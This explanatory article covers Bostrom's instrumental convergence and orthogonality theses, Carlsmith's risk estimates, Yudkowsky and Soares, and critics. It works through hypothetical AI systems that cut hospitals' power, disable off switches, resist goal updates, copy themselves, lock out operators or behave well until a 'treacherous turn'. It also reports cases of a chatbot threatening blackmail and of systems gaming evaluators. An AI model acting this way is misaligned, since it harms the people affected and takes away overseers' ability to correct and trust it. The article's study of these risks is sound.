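# Bostrom's Instrumental Convergence Argument, and Why Loss of Control of AI Is Treated as a Separate Risk from Military Misuse

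## Background: agents, goals and two kinds of danger

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and warned that a machine could come into conflict with people even if nobody designed or ordered it to do harm. Many researchers and governments now call this danger "loss of control" and list it separately from the danger that people, including armed forces, use AI to do harm. Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument.

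The two dangers can end in the same damage. Suppose an AI system controls a region's power grid. During a war, an army officer orders it to cut power to a city's hospitals, which is an unlawful attack. The system obeys, and patients on ventilators die.

Now suppose the same grid is operating in peacetime. An engineer gives the system the task of keeping a large factory supplied through the winter. One cold night, when power is short, the system works out that the surest way to keep the factory running is to disconnect the hospitals. It does so, and patients on ventilators die. Nobody wanted this, but nobody had thought to forbid it. The wartime blackout would not have happened without the officer, but the winter blackout has no such culprit. It happened because the task, as the engineer gave it, left out things people cared about.

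### Agents and their goals

For this argument, an agent is a system that chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about some outcome. A chess program is an agent within the game, because it compares moves by the positions they would lead to. A thermostat switches the heating on below a set temperature without predicting what will follow, so it is not an agent in this sense.

The software industry uses "AI agent" more practically. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, defines an AI agent as a system that performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. A product that books flights and writes code is an AI agent in this sense however it chooses its actions, but Bostrom's argument applies to it only if its actions depend on the outcomes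 it expects. Much of the dispute between Bostrom and his critics is about how far being an agent in the industry's sense implies choosing actions in this way.

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it wants only because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom gives the example of a tax return. People file it to avoid trouble that would interfere with many things they care about, but hardly anyone cares about the form itself. If a government abolished income tax, people would no longer have the goal of filing. Agents drop instrumental goals that have stopped being useful and adopt new ones as they learn, but a final goal doesn't depend on being useful for anything else. In the winter blackout, keeping the factory supplied is the system's final goal and disconnecting the hospitals is an instrumental one, which it can adopt without any hostility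 to hospitals.

Bostrom warns against attributing human motives to machines, as people do when they say a car didn't want to start. Here, saying that the grid system "wants" the factory to run means that it chooses the actions it expects to keep the factory running. This doesn't imply that the system has feelings or is conscious.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in an equally narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, with no claim about wisdom or morality. He illustrates this with a character from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would always choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit held that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and doesn't need to, because the man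 could still be excellent at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays, which is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a system might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at getting results, because he wants to predict what different kinds of system would do. For that purpose, the skill matters more than whether it should be called reason. In everyday speech, intelligence often includes some sense of what is worth doing, so readers who assume that meaning can easily take his claim to be much stranger than it is.

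A superintelligence is a system whose reasoning far exceeds that of any human in practically every field that matters.

### Expected utility

Agents rarely know for certain what their actions will lead to. The standard account says they should maximise expected utility, which means choosing the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

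Suppose the grid system's designers score each night 100 if the factory runs without a break and 0 otherwise. The factory has a 90% chance of running all night if the system leaves the hospitals connected, and a 99% chance if it cuts them off.

- Leave them connected: 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 = 90
- Cut them off: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99

The system cuts off the hospitals because doing so gains nine points and the harm to them isn't part of its score. Including that harm helps only if the designers set the penalty high enough. With a penalty of 5 for a hospital blackout, cutting them off still scores higher, 94 to 90. Any penalty above 9 reverses the choice.

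At a penalty of 15, a system with no weather forecast leaves the hospitals connected, because that scores 90 and cutting them off scores 84. But the 90% chance that the factory runs with the hospitals connected is an average over mild and cold nights. Suppose that one night in five is bitterly cold, and that on those nights the factory has a 50% chance of running with the hospitals connected and a 95% chance with them cut off. On mild nights it is certain to run either way. With a reliable forecast, the system leaves the hospitals connected on mild nights, scoring 100, and cuts them off on cold nights, scoring 95 − 15 = 80 instead of 50. Its average score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96, which is 6 points higher than its best score without the forecast.

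Decision theorists define the value of information as this difference, as Bostrom notes, and in the standard model it is never negative. (The model is simplified, and assumes, for instance, that other agents cannot see this one's internal workings.) So getting the forecast becomes an instrumental goal that follows from the calculation, although nobody mentioned the weather in the system's instructions.

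This is an idealisation. Developers train today's AI agents on very large amounts of data and then adjust them with feedback, rather than writing down a table of scores for the system to maximise. They cannot fully predict how the resulting agents will behave.

### Misalignment, misuse, loss of control and plain error

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want it to pursue. The winter blackout is invented, but smaller real cases have occurred. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", though nobody had intended it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

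The same experts describe two ways misalignment arises. First, developers may train a system towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could not have determined from the training scores which goal the agent had learned.

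Misuse is harm that a person or organisation intentionally causes with an AI system. Military misuse is misuse by armed forces or other armed groups, such as using AI to carry out an unlawful attack or seize power. The officer's grid system was aligned with the officer, because it did what the officer wanted. A system that followed the officer's wishes more faithfully would have been a better weapon. Whether a system is aligned depends on whom it is meant to be aligned with, and developers, users and society at large may disagree about that.

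Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is hard or impossible. A misaligned system can still be under control. If the engineers see the hospital lines go dead and reconnect them within a minute, they have kept control of the system. They have lost control if it has also locked them out, because reconnecting the hospitals would endanger the factory's supply, and has copied itself to other machines so that switching off the original would not stop it. Loss of control can overlap with misuse, since somebody could instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control.

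An accident caused by plain error is a third kind of danger. Suppose the grid system misreads a meter and opens the wrong breaker. The hospitals lose power again, but nobody wanted the blackout and it served no goal the system was pursuing. AI systems routinely make mistakes of this sort, such as fabricating information, writing flawed code and giving misleading advice. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more competent system would misread fewer meters, but competence would not have prevented the winter blackout, because a better planner would only have found the hospital lines sooner.

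### The dispute

Bostrom holds that almost any final goal, pursued with enough intelligence, gives an agent reasons to survive and gain resources. He also holds that high intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, so an advanced agent could threaten people who never meant any harm. Some critics accept the premise of an agent with goals but argue that the usefulness of a means does not show that the agent will pursue it. Others see no reason why advanced AI should be an agent that single-mindedly pursues goals. Still others think the main danger is the people who use AI. The four sides disagree about what the mathematical results on agents with randomly chosen goals prove, and about what present AI systems do when a task gives them a reason to resist shutdown or acquire more than they need. They also disagree about whether loss of control and military misuse need separate treatment or whether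 the same precautions would work for both.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents now work for long stretches without help, at least on software. The usual measure is the "50% time horizon" of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the time people need for software tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of solving (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR published its latest measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, found that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, and put the average doubling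 time since 2019 at seven months.

The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty does rise with human time at the lengths now in question, so the recent gains are not an artefact of the similar difficulty of 2-to-30-minute tasks.

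Agents do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and less well where success is a matter of judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

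Results are similar for ordinary office and laboratory work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that involve running trained models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

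Some AI systems can take on a task, plan, use tools and keep going for the equivalent of days of human work. Misuse, error and misalignment are all concerns with these systems, and researchers can study each by experiment. No superintelligence exists. AI has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, which people had been unable to do alone, but a superintelligence would have to surpass people in practically every field, not just mathematics. Bostrom's most alarming conclusions are about a superintelligence, so they rest on argument alone.

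Loss of control falls somewhere between the two. An AI system would need to be able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that existing systems were not yet capable enough to do this. Week-long tasks are most relevant to the ability to carry out long plans, which has improved a good deal since then.

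## Bostrom's case: almost any goal gives reasons to survive and gain resources

In 2012 Bostrom built on the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that even a machine with a harmless goal could do harm. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show the same "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, keep themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

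At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, a speaker on the ethics of military robots suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied in his own talk, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that chess machines could be dangerous too. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play if it is unplugged, so letting that happen would serve its goal very badly, and more computing power would improve its chess. Omohundro therefore expected a powerful chess robot to resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers had taken great care. He later put the point about survival into one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), and reported that his nine-year-old nephew could easily explain it to friends.

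This assumes that the robot pursues its goal efficiently, but a real program might act inconsistently. Omohundro answered this objection with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent is open to such losses unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting, but Omohundro argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite its own code would look for every weakness and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix. He thought it hopeless to prevent this by denying the machine access to its code, because a capable machine would look for a way around the restriction, perhaps by building a second machine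 without it.

### What Bostrom changed

Bostrom kept the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. An instrumental goal need not involve any urge. For example, a person can have the goal of filing a tax return without feeling an urge to file it.

Bostrom also relied less than Omohundro on the prediction that machines will become fully rational. An agent with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a bookmaker who offers it the right set of bets. But an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by staying incoherent and saves some effort. Bostrom's argument needs only an agent that is good at finding means to its ends, which is a weaker assumption than Omohundro's and easier to defend.

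Bostrom also added a separate thesis about which goals a machine could have. Omohundro had said "I don't care what the goal is". But Omohundro's argument works only if the robot keeps chess as its goal however intelligent it becomes, and many people doubt that it would.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom answers that doubt with the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He imagines a graph with these two axes, where nearly every point is a possible agent. Some of these agents are superintelligent and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi or making paperclips.

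The simplest support for the thesis is that a search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. In one variant of chess, each side tries to lose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that if you program a sophisticated system to lose at chess, making it smarter will make it better at losing and won't lead it to see that winning is the right thing to do.

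Someone might object that chess is a special case, and that a truly intelligent agent would form true beliefs about what is good and act on them. Bostrom notes that this objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, he argues, any one of three possibilities would save the thesis. An agent could have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, it could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them, or its make-up could be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

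Bostrom adds minor caveats. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

More importantly, the thesis is only about which agents are possible "in principle", and doesn't estimate which ones people will build. Bostrom adds that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy. Carlsmith, who credits the point to the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that high intelligence and certain goals could still tend to go together in practice. So the thesis means we can't count on a clever enough machine being good, but it doesn't show that a bad one is likely.

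Bostrom also made a claim about likelihood. He thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human values. That is plausible if designers write the goal down, since "count the grains" is much shorter than a description of human values. It is much less clear for today's systems, whose goals come from training on huge amounts of human writing.

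### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom describes three ways to predict a machine's behaviour, even if its goals could be almost anything. The first is to consider who built the machine, what they wanted and how competent they were. The second applies if the machine is a digital copy of a human brain, since it may inherit human motives. The third is to ask what would help with nearly any goal, which doesn't require knowing the machine's actual goal. This method works better the more intelligent the machine is, because a more intelligent machine is more likely to notice what would help.

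The instrumental convergence thesis is that there are several instrumental goals of this kind. Achieving them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes this step from useful to pursued. Several researchers have tried to strengthen the case for the thesis by proving theorems about power. Bostrom himself argued for it by considering five instrumental goals one at a time.

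### Self-preservation and the off switch

Most goals extend into the future, and an agent that still exists then can usually help achieve them. An agent with such a goal therefore has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own existence.

Suppose a machine has a 95% chance of completing its task if nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. The machine can leave the off switch alone or disable it.

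- Leave it alone: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855
- Disable it: 0.95

A machine that values only the task raises its chance of success by 0.095 if it disables the switch, even if it has no fear of death. In general, the gain is the chance of being switched off multiplied by the chance of success if left running, so it is positive whenever both are above zero.

If the chance of being switched off is one in a thousand, disabling the switch is worth only 0.00095, and almost any drawback would outweigh it. The machine would also leave the switch alone if its goal included enough respect for the operators' wishes, meaning respect worth more than 0.095 in the original example.

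Disabling the switch may also fail. Suppose the operators would notice a failed attempt and switch the machine off for good. The attempt is then worth 0.95 multiplied by its chance of success, which exceeds the 0.855 from leaving the switch alone only if that chance is above 90%. A machine with a 50% chance of success would leave the switch alone (0.475 against 0.855), while one with the same goal and a 95% chance would try to disable it (0.9025 against 0.855).

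Bostrom claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. An agent has no instrumental reason to survive if its goal doesn't concern the future, or if it has what Omohundro calls a "perverse" goal, such as turning itself off. Software agents may also be able to copy themselves. If an exact copy is already running elsewhere on the same task, switching off the original doesn't reduce the chance of success much, because the agent only needs something capable to keep pursuing the goal.

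### Keeping the same goals

For that reason Bostrom considers "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's present final goals, even more fundamental than survival. An agent is more likely to work for its present goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from changing them.

The grid system from the winter blackout illustrates this. Under its original goal, cutting off the hospitals scores 99 and leaving them connected scores 90. The engineers propose an update that subtracts 15 points for a hospital blackout, so that the system would leave the hospitals connected. But if the system judges the update by its current goal, the update lowers its expected score from 99 to 90, which gives it a reason to refuse.

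The argument applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent changes its instrumental goals as it learns. Bostrom lists four kinds of reason why an agent might deliberately change even its final goals.

- Social signalling: other agents may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust. It could then pay to adopt keeping promises as a final goal and let the others check that the change is real.
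- Social preferences: others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may want to satisfy them or to frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own goals: an agent may have the final goal of becoming, say, the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Storage costs: if part of a goal takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete it.

People do this too. In Bostrom's example, a couple may decide to have a child expecting to love the child for its own sake later, even though they don't care much for children at the time.

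The exception for social preferences could matter a good deal in practice, since AI developers have strong preferences about their systems' goals and control whether those systems run. An agent that expected its developers to delete it unless its goals changed might accept the change or only pretend to, and Bostrom's list can't be used to predict which.

How the designers define the goal also matters. Omohundro considers a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to win games, it has a reason to protect the counter from tampering, but if its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess. He compares raising the number this way to the behaviour of laboratory rats that gave up food to press a lever that stimulated their pleasure centres.

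### Better thinking and better technology

Better reasoning usually leads to better decisions, so many agents have a reason to improve their own intelligence and to gather information, as the grid system did with the weather forecast. But Bostrom qualifies this instrumental goal more heavily than the others. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need to know much itself. Thinking also takes time, energy and memory, and some agents would be better off with less of it. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. An agent might also want to remain ignorant of something, either because it values that ignorance in itself or because ignorance makes its commitments more believable.

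Bostrom argues that an agent would value intelligence very highly if, in particular, its goals had no natural limit and it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. The extra intelligence might then let it shape the whole future as it preferred.

The fourth instrumental goal is better technology, which lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. For a program this could be a faster algorithm, and for an agent that builds things it could be cheaper materials. The gain has to outweigh the resources and effort needed to acquire the technology and learn to use it, and gains and losses depend on whose goals are in question. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have been right that the looms would make their skills worthless.

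Bostrom is most confident about what he calls a singleton, here a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could decide by itself what happens in the world. It would have reason to perfect nearly any technology that helped it reshape the world, including self-replicating spacecraft. But he says it might still not develop a technology if it had no use for it, if the work took too many resources, if the technology conflicted with its final goals, or if it had promised not to. It might also worry about its own stability, as a world government might refuse to develop weapons that rebels could later use. And without rivals, it wouldn't fear falling behind in an arms race, which is one of the main pressures on governments today.

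### Resources, and the agent that wants 32 paperclips

People usually gather far more than they need to live on, in large part because they want status, friends, mates and influence. One might infer that a machine with no interest in these would take only what it needed to run itself.

Bostrom rejects this inference. A resource's value depends on what the available technology can do with it, and mature technology could turn matter and energy into computers, backup systems or defences, which would serve almost any goal. Gathering resources would also take less effort, since building and launching a single self-replicating probe could start a process that settled a large part of the observable universe. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to collect resources elsewhere, since it could use them to make better plans for the planet and to guard it.

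Even a modest goal can give an agent reasons to keep gaining resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it is almost certain that it has succeeded, but it might have miscounted, or one of the clips might not meet the specification. Suppose it is 99% sure and each further check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence to 99.9%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. The next adds 0.09 points and the one after that 0.009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if nothing else the agent could do has a higher expected utility, it keeps checking and collecting resources to check with.

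The example depends on checks carrying no penalty. If each check carried a penalty equivalent to 0.001 percentage points, the agent would stop after the third, because the fourth would gain only 0.0009. Bostrom states this condition, saying that the agent pursues unlimited resources if there is "no relevant cost" in doing so. So a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited behaviour, but adding a small penalty for every action might, at least in a case this simple.

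Carlsmith gives a small-scale example of agents learning that resources are useful. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barricades. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the barricades, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their own room. Carlsmith cautions that it isn't clear how much planning these agents did, and that the experimenters seem to have designed the game to see whether tool use would emerge.

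Bostrom thinks an agent has less reason to gather resources when it has rivals. An agent competing with others of similar power may find that it would lose more than it gained by trying, or that the others have already taken everything within reach. He also says nobody fully understands the strategic questions facing a superintelligence that cannot rule out that others exist. These could be important qualifications to all five instrumental goals. They matter more now than they seemed to in 2012, because several companies are building very similar systems at the same time.

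### From instrumental goals to catastrophe

A superintelligence would have reasons to gather resources and remove threats, but it would not necessarily harm people. It might find that the best way to do both was to trade with people or help them. Bostrom agrees that this could happen, but he argues that the help would last only as long as it served the machine's goal. If a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating with it, its behaviour will take what he calls "a sinister turn". People might be a threat to such a machine, and their bodies contain matter it could use.

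Bostrom developed this into a fuller argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete domination of the world. If an AI system can improve itself quickly, the first superintelligence might gain such a lead before any rival or government could respond. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence could therefore shape the future, that its final goals could be nothing like ours, and that it would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit. He presented these claims as the outline of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. By "default" he meant what happens if nobody finds a way to prevent it, and much of the book is about ways to do so.

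Bostrom argued that a system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while it is still weak. This is a problem for the obvious safeguard, which is to watch a system during that period and give it more freedom only if it behaves well. He called the moment when such a system stops behaving well the "treacherous turn". The same problem arises in the off-switch example, where the machine with even odds of beating its operators leaves the switch alone. Operators who took this as proof of good intentions would be wrong, because the machine's goal would be the same once its odds passed 90%.

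If this objection is right, good behaviour now doesn't show that a system is safe, because an unsafe system might also behave well while it waits for an opportunity. But the objection applies only to systems that can reason about their long-term prospects and hide what they are doing. If a system can do neither, its good behaviour is ordinary evidence of its safety.

### Carlsmith's six premises

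Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and tried to state the argument so that readers could test it one step at a time. He left out some of Bostrom's more contested assumptions, so his version doesn't require an AI that improves itself extremely fast, a single system that dominates the world, or an agent that maximises a utility function.

The argument requires systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And that model is good enough for them to predict what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve.

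The danger Carlsmith describes is also narrower than misalignment in general. In his own power grid example, a system is supposed to supply two towns but, because of a fault in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The problem would be different in kind if the system hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better or resisted being removed from the grid. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

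Carlsmith calls the link between these two problems "Instrumental Convergence" and treats it as an empirical claim: a system that plans strategically for a bad objective will, by default, also tend to seek power in ways nobody intended. He accepts that there could be exceptions, since training will presumably punish any power-seeking that people can see and might produce systems that never consider such plans. But he suspects that this would be hard to arrange, because such a system would understand the world well enough to see that power would help, yet would have to keep overlooking it.

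Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

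| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | His running product | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
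| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's total is therefore about 5%, though he asked readers to hold the figures "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He noted that splitting an argument into many steps can push the total down, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. He also noted that his estimate could be too high because most of the people he discussed these questions with were already worried about them.

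In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total estimate to above 10%, and *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* gave the same figure in March 2023. AI progress alone can account for part of an increase like this. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled and keeps Carlsmith's other four numbers gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or just under 10%.

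The superforecasters put the overall probability at 1%, although multiplying their separate answers gives only about 0.2%, so their figures don't quite fit together. They were more inclined than Carlsmith to think that people would build these systems and that safe ones would be much harder to make. They were less inclined to think that the failures would be enormous or that people would fail to contain them, giving the latter a 5% probability compared with his 40%. They also gave a 6% probability to an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across the board) arrives by 2070.

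Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little in response. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and nobody knows whether a good record on questions that resolve within a few years carries over to questions about 2070. He also regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. Both points are reasonable, but the comparison still shows that the disagreement is mostly about how well people would respond once things started to go wrong, a question that instrumental convergence does very little to settle.

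### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the probability far higher. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on these questions since long before today's AI systems existed, and they mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. They argue that developers cannot choose what a modern AI system ends up wanting, because it is grown through training rather than designed piece by piece, and that a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly want something other than human welfare. In their view, it would then have the reasons Bostrom described to survive and gain resources, and people would lose any conflict with it.

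In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research scientists say that smarter-than-human AI will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops it this decade. In Carlsmith's terms, they are close to certain about the steps where he hesitated. The institute was also unwilling to rule out that AI more capable than any human would arrive within a year or two.

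The two authors want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

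Someone can accept instrumental convergence without being this pessimistic. Omohundro wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that giving machines goals aligned with human values was extremely hard, though he warned that simple proposals tend to bring the same problems back in a more complicated form. The disagreement is over how hard alignment is, which the convergence thesis doesn't address.

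### What Bostrom has written since 2024

Bostrom's emphasis has changed. In his next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asks what people would live for if superintelligence went well and left them with nothing they needed to do. According to The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways*, he remains optimistic and sees strong forces behind further AI development, including economic gain, new medicines and military incentives.

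The 2026 paper goes further. Bostrom objects to comparing the development of superintelligence with Russian roulette. He thinks it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine changes radically. His simplest model assumes that people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, it lowers everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of the bad outcome, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

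(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Most of the work in this calculation is done by the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the same formula would allow a risk of no more than 33%.

Bostrom then asks when to launch a superintelligence, since waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer while people continue to die. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a superintelligence becomes possible to build, when researchers can study the actual system. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best policy is to move quickly to that point and then pause, often for a few months to a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

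The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, and says it shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom has changed his view of what to do about the danger, but he still counts "catastrophic misalignment" among the risks and does not retract the orthogonality or convergence theses in the paper. In his model, the reader supplies the probability of disaster. His interest in the benefits is not entirely new either. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) asked whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence, and also warned that it might become unstoppably powerful and would need human-friendly motivations.

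The result also depends heavily on whose interests count. The 2026 paper considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Those generations would lose everything through extinction but very little through a delay of some decades. Bostrom cites his earlier finding that, when future generations are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. A reader as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would also put *x* above 97%, and launching would then be inadvisable even under the simple model.

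## The first objection: a useful means need not be pursued

In Bostrom's model of when to launch a superintelligence, the reader supplies the probability that the launch goes badly. That probability depends partly on whether an AI system that would benefit from power would try to get it. The philosophers David Thorstad, Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin think Bostrom is too quick to infer that a system would seek power just because it would benefit from it. All three grant, at least for the sake of argument, that advanced AI will have goals.

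### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence contains two claims joined by the word "implying". Thorstad separates them and adds a third, which he thinks any argument for existential risk needs. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
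- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The fact that something would help an agent achieve a goal doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, because the agent may care about other things too. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He admits that he sometimes compromises these values, but says he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain.

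Even an agent with no scruples might not pursue a means that would serve its ends. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and he might well fail. He also notes that the common claim that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to gain resources is ambiguous. It could mean that having the resources would be valuable to the machine, which is fairly easy to show, or that pursuing them would be rational, which is harder to show. A prediction of the machine's behaviour requires the second claim.

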